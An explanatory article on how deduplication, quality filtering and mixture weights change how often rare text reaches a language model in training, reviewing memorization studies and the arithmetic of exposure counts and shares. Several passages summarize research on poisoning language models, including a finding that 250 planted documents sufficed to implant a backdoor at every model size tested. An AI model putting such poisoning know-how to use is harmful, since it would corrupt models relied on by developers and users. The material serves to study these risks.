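# How deduplication, filtering and mixture weights change the effect of rare training data

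## What happens to a rare document before a model is trained on it?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its training data comes mostly from the web, and developers rework that data heavily before training begins. Deduplication deletes repeated pages. Filtering removes pages that look like junk or score badly on a quality measure. Mixture weights set how much of the training data comes from each source. Developers take these steps to make training cheaper and models better, but each step also changes how often a particular text appears in training. The change hardly matters for common text, but a claim that appears on only a thousand pages may appear in training thousands of times or never, depending on choices developers made without considering that claim.

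Rare text may contain a private address, an obscure fact, or examples that somebody planted to change how the model behaves. Researchers who run experiments on any of these face the same question of whether the effect depends on how many times the model is trained on the text or on the text's share of the training data.

### From web page to training text

According to *FLUX* (2026), published recipes for turning web crawls into training data differ in their filters and classifiers, but their core design is "largely homogeneous", so one recipe can represent the rest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for most stages of the pipeline behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

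A web page enters the training pipeline when Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, saves a copy of it. The archive revisits sites, so it may hold many copies of the same page. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl dumps, up to the end of 2024. Software then extracts the readable text from each page's code and loses some of it for technical reasons. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated reader comments on archived pages and ran the pages through the extraction software the Olmo team used, which kept 71.9% of the comments.

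Rule-based filters then reject pages whose addresses are on a blocklist and pages that are too short, too long, repetitive, or full of symbols or spam phrases. A small language identifier removes pages that are not in English. 38.8 billion documents, about 15%, passed these filters.

The Olmo team then deduplicated in three rounds. Exact deduplication computes a short code from each document's full text and keeps one document per code, which cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents. Fuzzy deduplication finds near-duplicates, which differ only by small edits such as a new header. It uses MinHash, which condenses the word sequences in a document into a short signature, so that similar documents get similar signatures. This round left 9.8 billion documents. The last round cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from otherwise distinct documents, keeping at least one occurrence of each.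 It removed 14% of the text but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion. Together, the three rounds reduce a page with 600 copies to a single copy but leave a rare page with no near-duplicates mostly intact.

Some developers add copies back after deduplication. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents a 70-billion-parameter model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, recommends global deduplication because it makes repetition "a design choice, not an accident". The K2 team then repeats web documents according to how many copies it found. Documents with two to five copies get a weight of 3, those with 101 to 1,000 copies get a weight of 8, and those with more than 1,000 get a weight of 10.

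A quality classifier, a small model that rates documents so developers can keep the best, then scores the remaining documents. The Olmo team trained its classifier with chat data, instruction data and plain-language explanations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones. A high score therefore means that a page resembles the good examples. The score doesn't directly measure whether the page is true or rare. The team sorted the collection into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, with no single cutoff for what to keep. An illustrative curve from Ettinger and colleagues drops the bottom 40% of the data and includes the top 5% seven times.

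The last choice before training is the mixture weight, the share of training tokens that comes from one source. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. To choose its weights, the Olmo team trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, fitted regressions that predict test performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. The team also capped repetition at roughly four to seven passes over any source.

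Pretraining, the long main stage, then runs through about 5.9 trillion tokens. The model does not always see a document whole. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes packing text into sequences of 16,384 tokens and cutting long documents at different points on each pass, so two exposures to the same long document differ slightly.

Midtraining follows pretraining and is a shorter stage on selected data. For Olmo 3 it covers 100 billion tokens, and 22.5% of them come from a high-quality subset of web pages, so a top-scoring page can appear again. The Olmo 3 team also saves small, valuable sources for this stage, reasoning that they would be too small to have an effect in pretraining. A billion tokens is less than 0.02% of the pretraining mix but 1% of the midtraining mix. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant through stages such as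 supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mostly uses purpose-built examples. It may weaken what the model learned from a web page, as it did in the experiments of Graf and colleagues.

Deduplication and filtering remove most text before training. In one simulation, 28.8% of the pages whose comments had survived extraction passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three stages. Reflection's English-language and technical web text shrank from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion after fuzzy deduplication, to 19.5 trillion after rule-based filters, and to 9.7 trillion after quality classifiers.

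### Exposure count and share

Two numbers measure how much of a rare text is left after the data is processed. The exposure count is how many times a model meets a given text, fact or pattern during training. The share is the fraction of training tokens that come from a given kind of text.

A claim's share of the training data can change while the number of times it appears stays the same. Suppose a model meets a claim 400 times in a training run of one trillion tokens. If the developer adds another trillion tokens of unrelated text, the count is still 400 but the share halves. Either number alone may not be enough to predict the claim's effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments that varied the poisoned fraction and the size of the training set separately. The rate of the planted behavior depended on both. With few poisoned examples, too much clean data lowered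 the rate again, so the count alone did not determine the rate either.

### An accounting formula

The stages of the pipeline multiply, which gives a simple estimate of the exposure count:

exposures = pages in the crawl × fraction kept by deduplication × pass rate × epochs

epochs = mixture weight × total training tokens / tokens in the source

The pass rate is the fraction of a given kind of document that a filter keeps. An epoch is one full pass over a source, and a model trains on a small source with a large mixture weight for many epochs.

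In an invented example, a crawl contains 1,000 pages that state some claim, and 600 of them are copies of one page. Deduplication leaves 401 pages, and a quality filter with a 25% pass rate keeps about 100 of those. These pages belong to a source of 50 billion tokens, which the developer gives 20% of a one-trillion-token run. That share is 200 billion tokens, or four epochs of the source, so the model is trained on the claim about 400 times. At 1,000 tokens a page, those exposures total about 400,000 tokens, or 0.00004% of training.

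Without deduplication, and with everything else unchanged, 250 pages pass the filter on average and the claim appears 1,000 times in training, for a share of 0.0001%. But the 600 copies are the same text, so a classifier gives them all the same score and they pass or fail together. The number of exposures stays at about 400 if they fail and rises to about 2,800 if they pass, with 2,400 of those coming from copies of a single page.

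Deduplication also shrinks the source. It removed three quarters of the documents in Olmo 3's web collection. If the example's source were four times as large without it, at 200 billion tokens, the same 20% weight would cover only one epoch, and the model would be trained on the claim an average of 250 times instead of 1,000. On those assumptions, deduplication increases the model's exposure to the claim.

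The same formula gives different results for two ways of doubling a training run. If a developer adds a trillion tokens from new sources and still makes four passes over the old data, the count stays at 400 and the share halves. If the developer instead keeps every mixture weight and trains for twice as long, the run makes eight passes over the old data, so the count rises to 800 and the share stays the same. "More data" can mean either, and a study's result may depend on which method it used.

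The number of passes can be very uneven in real training runs. The table takes figures from the *Beam Model Technical Report* for a run of 23.8 trillion tokens, and from Ettinger and colleagues for a run of 5.93 trillion. For Olmo 3, the last column is training tokens divided by unique tokens.

| Run and source | Unique tokens | Mixture weight | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, English web | 5.519 trillion | 35.00% | 1.51 |
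| Beam, code | 3.647 trillion | 35.47% | 2.32 |
| Beam, multilingual web | 1.669 trillion | 5.00% | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3, Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Olmo 3, math web pages | 34.1 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| Olmo 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

A figure below one means some of the source never reaches the model. An average page from Olmo 3's math sites appears in training between six and seven times as often as an average Wikipedia page. Exposure also varies within a source, because repetition depends on quality tier, so some pages are used several times and others not at all. Only 3.15 billion of Olmo 3's 9.67 billion Common Crawl documents contributed to the final mix.

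In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) fitted a law in which each further epoch over the same text lowers a model's prediction error by less than the one before. For a model of 134 million parameters, four epochs over the same text lowered error as much as between 3.0 and 3.9 epochs of fresh text would. This result concerns general prediction error across a corpus and does not carry over directly to a single page, where repetition may be what enables a model to recite it.

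### The enrichment factor

The pass rate in the formula belongs to the pages that state the claim, and it can differ a good deal from the pass rate of the whole corpus. The first divided by the second is the enrichment factor:

If a filter keeps 30% of cooking pages and 10% of all pages, the enrichment factor is 30 / 10 = 3. Cooking pages that made up 1% of the corpus before filtering make up 3% after it.

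The filter has thrown away most of the cooking pages and tripled their share. If the source keeps its mixture weight, the exposure count triples too, because the source is now a tenth of its old size and the model goes through it ten times as often. (A cap on repetition would stop this early.)

Factors of this size occur in practice, sometimes for unwanted text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested junk text of the kind that automated traps serve to web crawlers. Because the junk was all in English, 99.6% of it passed a language filter, compared with 24.3% of the raw crawl, an enrichment factor of about 4. Reflection's pipeline deliberately enriched math pages by a factor of 3. After deduplication, its filters kept 55% of the tokens in math pages and about 18% of all web tokens. General English pages had a factor of 0.77, so their share fell.

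### Compute-optimal training

The formula also needs the total number of training tokens, and here experiments and commercial practice have drifted apart. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and described the final loss L, a measure of prediction error, as

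L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D, so a larger model leaves room for less text. When the exponents α and β are equal, the loss is lowest at D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). The budget has dropped out of that expression, which is why one ratio can serve for models of every size. With α at about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, values given in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the ratio is 20.

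Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how model size and training text should grow, and found each time that they should grow in nearly equal proportion. They tested this prediction with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. Compute-optimal training has since meant using about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the "Chinchilla" rule.

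Under this rule, the training set grows with the model. The 400,000 tokens in the worked example would be 0.002% of the data for a one-billion-parameter model and 0.0002% for a ten-billion-parameter one. An experiment that follows the rule and keeps the number of rare documents fixed therefore reduces their share of the data as the model grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, used this design to show that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested.

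Developers now train models for much longer than is compute-optimal. Among 257 base models, Huang and colleagues found a median of 1,040 training tokens per parameter for ordinary models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, the median was 1,640 per active parameter. At 1,040 tokens per parameter, a given number of exposures makes up about a fiftieth of the share of training data that it would in a compute-optimal run of the same model. Anyone who applies a laboratory result to a commercial model therefore has to decide whether to match the number of exposures or their share of the data, and the two can give very different answers.

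### Four kinds of outcome

Studies of rare training data measure four things. Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training text, which researchers usually test by giving the model the opening and checking the continuation. Factual recall is the ability to answer questions about what a text stated, in any wording. A backdoor is a behavior, learned from planted examples, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the fraction of prompts with the trigger that produce the behavior. General behavior covers tendencies that need no trigger, such as favoring one car maker over another. Graf and colleagues measured such a preference by swapping the two makers' names in otherwise identical sentences and checking which version the model gave a higher probability.

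A finding about verbatim memorization need not hold for factual learning, partly because memorization depends on repeated exposure to one exact string, whereas a model can learn a fact from many different wordings. In the worked example, deduplication cuts exposures to the copied page from as many as 2,400 to at most four, which makes the model far less likely to recite it. The model still sees the claim 400 times, in about 100 versions.

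The tests also differ in how strong an effect they require. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the earlier OLMo 2 model, inserted documents into training once and compared each with a similar document left out. Across 4,832 pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner 85.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so a single exposure clearly has a measurable effect. But the average gain was 0.0221 nats per token, which made each token about 2% more probable. A change that small will seldom enable the model to reproduce a page word for word if it couldn't before.

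Competition from the rest of the training data probably matters too. An unusual trigger phrase rarely appears in ordinary text, so the clean data contains little that would teach the model a different response to it. A preference between two well-known companies competes with all the other text about them, and adding clean data may add more opposing text. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to shift an opinion.

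## How much memorization does deduplication prevent?

In the best-known experiment, deduplication cut verbatim copying about tenfold, but in a later comparison it made almost no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from what the deduplication software counted as a duplicate and how researchers tested the models. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes from models that are small by today's standards.

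### How memorization grows with copies

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on text from the Pile, their 825-gigabyte training set. A random sample would have contained almost no heavily copied text, so the researchers grouped sequences by number of copies and drew 1,000 from each of many narrow bands, such as six to eight copies or 724 to 861. For each sequence, they gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens and had it pick the most probable token at every step. They counted a sequence as memorized only if the model reproduced all 50 tokens exactly.

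The memorized fraction rose log-linearly as copies increased from 2 to about 900:

memorized fraction = a + b × log(copies)

Each doubling of the number of copies adds about the same number of percentage points to the share of sequences the models reproduce, whether from 4 copies to 8 or from 400 to 800. The models rarely reproduced strings with only a few copies. At 100 copies, the model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6% of sequences given 150 tokens of context.

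A model can guess some continuations without having seen them, such as a run of consecutive numbers. GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection, completed about 6% of the same prompts correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's successes were memorization. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the rate, and lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the largest model's rate from 33% to 65%.

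Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found a much steeper relation with a different test. They gave the models no prompt, let them generate large amounts of text, and counted how often 100-character sequences from the training data appeared in it. Their models had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. On average, a sequence with 10 copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If the rate follows a power law,

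rate = c × copies^p

then those figures give p = 3, and doubling the copies would multiply the rate by eight.

The two curves may differ partly because a model has to choose every token correctly in turn to produce a passage without help, so the probabilities multiply. If each token has a probability of 0.7, a 25-token passage has about a 0.01% chance of appearing. Raising each probability to 0.9 makes the passage hundreds of times more likely, with a chance of about 7%. The test by Carlini and colleagues gives a yes or no for each sequence, and the share marked yes cannot exceed 100%, which flattens the curve.

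Neither curve shows whether the exposure count or the share matters, because within one training set a text with twice as many copies also has twice the share. Kandpal and colleagues helped separate the two by training their smallest model for twice as many epochs, which doubles every text's exposure count and leaves its share unchanged. The expected number of regenerations roughly tripled at every level of duplication, so more exposures increased memorization even at a fixed share. This is well short of the eightfold rise that the copies curve implies, perhaps because heavily copied web text is often easy to learn for other reasons, such as much of it coming from templates.

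### How the software finds copies

Exact deduplication uses a hash function to compute the short code for each document. *AQL-Lite* (2026) describes a pipeline for training Arabic models that normalizes each document's text before hashing it. The method is reliable and takes little compute, but changing a single word produces a different code. C4, a large collection of web pages that Google researchers assembled from Common Crawl, had already gone through a version of this step that computed a code for each paragraph, but it still contained one 61-word passage 61,036 times.

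Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, reported that passage and developed two more thorough methods. The first uses a suffix array to find repeated passages inside documents that are otherwise different. The software joins the whole collection into one long string and considers every suffix, meaning the text from some position to the end. It then sorts the suffixes alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is:

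a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same passage next to each other. In "banana", the suffixes "ana" and "anana" are neighbors, and both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice. Comparing each entry in the sorted list with the next finds every repeat in one pass, without comparing every pair of documents.

Lee and colleagues removed repeats of at least 50 tokens. Shorter matches often occur by chance in ordinary language, and matches under 10 tokens are very common. The team checked 25-token matches by hand, found no false positives, and doubled the length to be safe. The suffix array for C4, a 350-gigabyte dataset, took up 1.5 terabytes.

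The second method, MinHash, represents each document as the set of its five-word sequences and defines the similarity of two documents as

s = sequences that both documents contain / distinct sequences in the two documents together

This ratio is the Jaccard index. Changing one word in the middle of a 104-word text changes five of its 100 five-word sequences, so the two versions share 95 of their 105 distinct sequences, a similarity of about 0.90.

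Computing s for every pair in a collection of hundreds of millions of documents would take too long, so MinHash estimates which pairs are worth checking. A hash function gives each five-word sequence an effectively random number, and the software records the smallest number in each document. Each distinct sequence across two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two documents have the same minimum only if they share that sequence, so the probability that their minimums match is s.

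The software repeats this with many hash functions and arranges the results in r groups of b. All b results in a group agree with probability s^b, so a group fails to match with probability 1 − s^b, and all r groups fail with probability (1 − s^b)^r. Two documents become a candidate pair if at least one group matches:

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

Lee and colleagues used b = 20 and r = 450, or 9,000 hash functions. For two documents with a similarity of 0.8, each group matches with probability 0.8^20, about 0.0115. With 450 groups, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9885^450, or about 99.5%. At a similarity of 0.7 the chance is about 30%, and at 0.5 it is about 0.04%. The software can therefore skip nearly all dissimilar pairs and still find nearly all close ones.

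The team then checked each candidate pair directly and counted it as a match only if its Jaccard index and edit similarity were both above 0.8. An edit similarity above 0.8 means that the edits needed to turn one document into the other amount to less than a fifth of the longer document's length. Documents linked by a chain of matches form a cluster. Most clusters in C4 were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 documents. Many clusters consisted of machine-generated pages that differed only in a place, product or date.

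### The C4 experiment

Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated 50-token passages. Each model went through its data about twice. They then had each model generate 100,000 unprompted texts of up to 512 tokens. They counted a token as copied if it belonged to a stretch of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data.

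| Training data | Copied output after 1 epoch | Copied output after 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The usual summary, that deduplication reduces copying tenfold, is a fair average of these results. One method reduced copying tenfold after one epoch and about sixfold after two, while the other reduced it fourteenfold and about ninefold. Only one model of this size was trained on each dataset, so the differences between the two methods could be due to chance.

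The reduction is large compared with the amount of text removed. In C4, 3.04% of documents were near-duplicates, and repeated passages made up 7.18% of tokens. This result would follow if the chance of a model regenerating a passage rises steeply with the number of copies, because the few passages with many copies would then account for most of the text it reproduces.

The models reproduced more memorized text when prompted. Given the first 32 tokens of a document that had duplicates, the model trained on the original C4 closely matched the real continuation over 40% of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated data did so less often. They still reproduced documents that originally had duplicates more often than documents that had always been unique, so deduplication had not removed all of the repetition.

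Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the larger models improved on Wikipedia articles. Lee and colleagues mentioned possible drawbacks. Attributions often repeat across documents, so removing repeated passages could delete the attribution and leave the content. Some tasks also need memorization, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up.

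### The same models under other tests

In 2022, two groups retested these same models, so their results are further measurements of one experiment, not independent replications.

Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from the original model and a million from the model trained without repeated passages. The original model's samples contained 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from the training data, and the other model's contained 68,090, a 21-fold reduction.

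Carlini and colleagues used prompts from the training data and found a smaller effect. For text with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained on deduplicated data memorized 1.2% of sequences, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original. Deduplication helped for text with up to about 100 copies and made no difference above that. The researchers suspected that the deduplication software had missed many slightly different copies of the most common text.

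The same deduplication reduced memorization by a factor of 3, 10 or 21, depending on the test. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), distinguishes extractable memorization, which someone can get out of a model without access to the training data, from discoverable memorization, which appears when the prompt is itself a passage from the training data. The larger reductions come from tests without prompts, which are closer to what an outsider or an ordinary user would see, but the threefold reduction is a better guide to what the model has stored.

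All three tests also require an exact match. According to Satvaty and colleagues, an earlier study found that including close matches can double the memorization measured.

### Why later gains were smaller

EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023, seemed to offer a cleaner comparison. They come in two sets with the same range of sizes, one trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave each model the first 32 tokens of its training sequences and checked whether it produced the next 32. The models trained on the deduplicated copy memorized only slightly less.

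Biderman and colleagues pointed out that the comparison is flawed because the deduplicated models trained for 1.5 epochs, so they saw about half of the remaining text twice. This extra exposure may have offset some of the benefit of deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the epochs triples regeneration. If that also applied here, the extra half epoch would raise regeneration by a factor of about 1.9, which could hide a real gain. This estimate is rough because the finding comes from a much smaller model and a test without prompts.

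Deduplication did not reduce memorization in a test that didn't use training-data prompts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, prompted models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. At 1.4 billion parameters, memorized text made up 0.453% of the standard Pythia model's output and 0.578% of the deduplicated model's. At 6.9 billion, the figures were 0.548% and 0.596%. The deduplicated models also produced slightly more distinct memorized sequences. Their extra half epoch of training affects this comparison too, but any reduction from deduplication was too small to offset it.

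The kind of deduplication probably also matters. The Pythia team used MinHash on whole documents, which doesn't remove a passage repeated across many otherwise different pages. Lee and colleagues got a large reduction from whole-document MinHash on C4, but many of C4's repeated paragraphs had already been removed. Kandpal and colleagues found that both C4 and another collection with document-level deduplication still contained millions of 400-character sequences with ten or more copies.

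However, one comparison suggests that deduplication reduces memorization. Carlini and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models that Meta trained on a deduplicated dataset overlapping with the Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. But OPT's training data also lacked parts of the Pile and included new sources, so the team could not tell how much of the difference was due to deduplication.

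### Near-duplicates

Models can also memorize a text from inexact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) showed this by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books to which they had added artificial sequences of about 100 tokens. They measured memorization with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's predictions to guess whether a text was in its training data. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single copy of a sequence gave a score of 0.59, ten exact copies gave 0.90, and ten copies with four tokens replaced in each gave 0.87.

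This finding makes the curves relating memorization to the number of copies harder to interpret. In the Pile, almost 30% of the repeated sequences the researchers examined also had at least one near-duplicate with four or fewer replaced tokens, and a tenth had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. A sequence listed with 50 copies may therefore have affected the model as much as many more exact copies would. Inserting chosen texts a random number of times is a safer way to measure the relation.

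In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much a near-duplicate adds to memorization. They continued pretraining four models, each with roughly one to three billion parameters, on data that contained near-duplicates of a target sequence. They then calculated how many exact copies would have given the same score on a membership test. Dividing that number by the number of near-duplicates gives how many exact copies each near-duplicate is equivalent to. The ranges in the table cover all four models, and the single figures are for GPT-Neo.

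| Difference from the 100-token target | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Passages shuffled, reversing the order of 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |

The paraphrases kept the target's meaning but added less to memorization than copies with 15 random tokens replaced, which had a value of 0.43. GPT-4o's paraphrases added more than Llama's, and the main reason seems to be that they reused more of the original wording. Models of this size apparently memorize wording rather than meaning.

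The researchers searched SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens that had already been deduplicated at the document level. They picked sequences with about 1,000 exact copies and found that each also had some 4,000 close near-duplicates. Removing repeated 50-token passages would leave about 2,500 of the near-duplicates that differ from the target by up to 20 edits. At that distance, each counts for more than 0.3 of an exact copy, so together they might count for as much as 750 exact copies. This estimate assumes that the effects add up over thousands of near-duplicates, which the experiments did not test. That many remaining near-duplicates would explain why Carlini and colleagues found no benefit from deduplication for the most heavily copied text.

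The result applies to text with very many copies, such as Wikipedia articles about French towns that follow one template. A rare page usually has few near-duplicates for the software to miss.

### Passage-level deduplication in 2026

Newer pipelines, including Olmo 3's, often remove repeated passages as well as repeated documents. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition remained in a web corpus after MinHash had removed near-duplicate documents. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the text, lines with two to four occurrences 21.8%, and lines with more than 20 occurrences 11.1%. The researchers counted lines that differed only in numbers as the same line.

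The usual method for removing such passages has an odd effect on rare ones. A suffix array for a whole corpus is often too large to build, so developers split the corpus into parts, called shards, and search each part separately. Wang and colleagues analyzed a simplified case in which copies fall into N shards at random and the software deletes a passage wherever it occurs more than once in a shard. A copy survives only if none of the other copies lands in the same shard. For a passage with C copies, the probability is

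(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With 100 shards, if a passage has 10 copies, about nine remain on average, while a passage with 1,000 copies usually disappears altogether. This kind of deduplication therefore removes almost none of the text that has only a handful of copies, which includes much of the rare text that matters for privacy. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that a model regenerates a passage with 10 copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

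Wang and colleagues at Tencent replaced this accident with an explicit rule. Their software counts each passage across the whole corpus and decides how many copies to keep, with fewer kept if the passage is long or has a great many copies. Under their settings, it keeps about 12 of 33 copies of a 32-character line, about five of 10 copies of a 256-character passage, and one copy of any passage of 512 characters or more. It may keep extra copies to avoid cutting small holes in documents.

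To test the rule, the team trained models with 30 billion parameters on versions of an educational web corpus. Each training run covered 295 billion tokens, and even the smallest version had 800 billion, so no model repeated its data, which avoids the problem with the Pythia comparison. The average score on eight benchmarks was 51.89 without further deduplication and 51.51 with document-level MinHash alone. Adding a step that kept exactly one copy of each passage raised it to 52.14, and the new rule raised it to 52.90. Suffix arrays with shards scored 52.79, so the new rule's advantage over existing practice is small.

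The results from Wang and colleagues give developers a reason to keep several copies of short passages, though the study did not measure memorization. The older experiments suggest that those copies make recitation more likely, so a developer who chooses a deduplication method by benchmark scores may end up with more memorization than one who keeps a single copy of each passage.

Even strict passage-level deduplication misses short repeated strings. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) notes that an email address can recur in many otherwise unique documents without creating a 50-token match.

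### Text that appears only once

Deduplication has nothing to remove when a text appears only once, but such text is also hard to extract. In the experiments of Kandpal and colleagues, membership tests did no better than chance on generated sequences with a single copy in the training data, while the best test scored up to 0.90 on heavily duplicated ones. The privacy paper *Position* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the danger of models reciting text that appeared fewer than four times in training. Carlini and colleagues also found that their models rarely memorized text seen once, but expected larger models to memorize many sequences with only a few copies.

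A different measure can detect effects too weak for recitation. Counterfactual memorization compares models that trained on a text with models that did not:

counterfactual memorization of x = average loss on x without x in training − average loss on x with x in training

A positive result means that training on the text made it easier to predict. A precise estimate requires training hundreds or thousands of models. The OLMo 2 study described earlier used a related measure that needs less compute, comparing inserted documents with similar ones that were left out.

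Counterfactual memorization and recitation can rank texts very differently. If a passage has 10,000 copies, removing one hardly changes the model's predictions, so that copy scores close to zero on counterfactual memorization even though the model can recite the passage. After deduplication, the model can learn the passage only from the remaining copy, so that copy's score could rise even as the risk of recitation falls.

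Kandpal and colleagues found a hint of this when they compared three membership tests on text generated by the original and deduplicated C4 models. Two tests became much weaker after deduplication, with scores falling from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The third, which approximates counterfactual memorization by comparing the model with one trained on other data, barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.87. The deduplicated model reproduced far less training text, but the third test could still identify the text it did reproduce. However, the two models reproduced different passages, and the deduplicated model's may have been easier to identify.

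### The same claim in different words

Exact hashing, suffix arrays and MinHash all detect repeated wording. If a hundred people describe an event in their own words, all hundred descriptions survive. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even heavily deduplicated collections contain paraphrased templates and pages that repeat one another's content. Some developers also use semantic deduplication, which represents each document's meaning numerically and removes documents whose representations are close together. This can miss pages that make the same claim but differ in everything else.

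This gap may not matter much for recitation, since paraphrases added little to the memorization of exact wording in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. It matters more for what a model learns from the text. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. A strong model may thus learn from a hundred rewordings of one page much as it would from a hundred exact copies, but standard deduplication would keep all the rewordings and only one of the copies.

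## When does deduplication give rare text more weight?

When deduplication removes copies of a page, all other text makes up a larger share of the corpus. Text with no copies gains the most. This text may include obscure facts, but it may also include gibberish, and developers have disagreed about whether giving it more weight is worthwhile.

### Deduplication as reweighting

In this example, a corpus contains ten equally long documents: six copies of page A, two of page B, and one each of pages C and D. Deduplication keeps one copy of each page. The last two columns show how often each page appears in a training run of 20 documents.

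| Page | Copies | Share before | Share after | Exposures before | Exposures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 25% | 12 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 20% | 25% | 4 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 10% | 25% | 2 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 10% | 25% | 2 | 5 |

Page B gains share even though it loses a copy. The enrichment factor explains why. A page with c copies has a pass rate of 1/c, so

enrichment factor = average copies per distinct page / copies of this page

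The average here is 10/4 = 2.5 copies per page, which gives factors of 0.42 for page A, 1.25 for page B and 2.5 for pages C and D. Any page with fewer copies than average gains weight.

The exposure counts rise only because the run still covers 20 documents. The model would train on page C once in a single pass over either corpus.

A claim spread over many distinct pages gains as page C does, but a claim on one heavily copied page loses share.

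Deduplication gives uncopied text more weight when a corpus contains more copied text. Near-duplicates made up only 3% of the documents in C4, so removing them barely changed the shares of the remaining documents. The educational web corpus that Wang and colleagues used shrank from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion when they removed near-duplicate documents, so a page with no copies took up about six times its former share.

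Larger crawls contain a higher proportion of duplicates. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a filtered web dataset, one built from 20 times as many crawl files as the other. Fuzzy duplicates made up 33% of the smaller version and 83% of the larger. Removing them would multiply an uncopied page's share of the dataset by about 1.5 in the smaller version and 6 in the larger. An experiment on a small piece of the web will therefore understate the effect of deduplication on a full-sized corpus.

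Deduplication also shifts the balance between subjects. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, fuzzy deduplication removed 53% of the tokens in general English pages but only 36% of those in math pages, so math's share of the web text rose by about a third before any quality filter ran. A developer can reverse a shift between sources by changing the mixture weights, but not a shift within a source.

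### FineWeb's two versions

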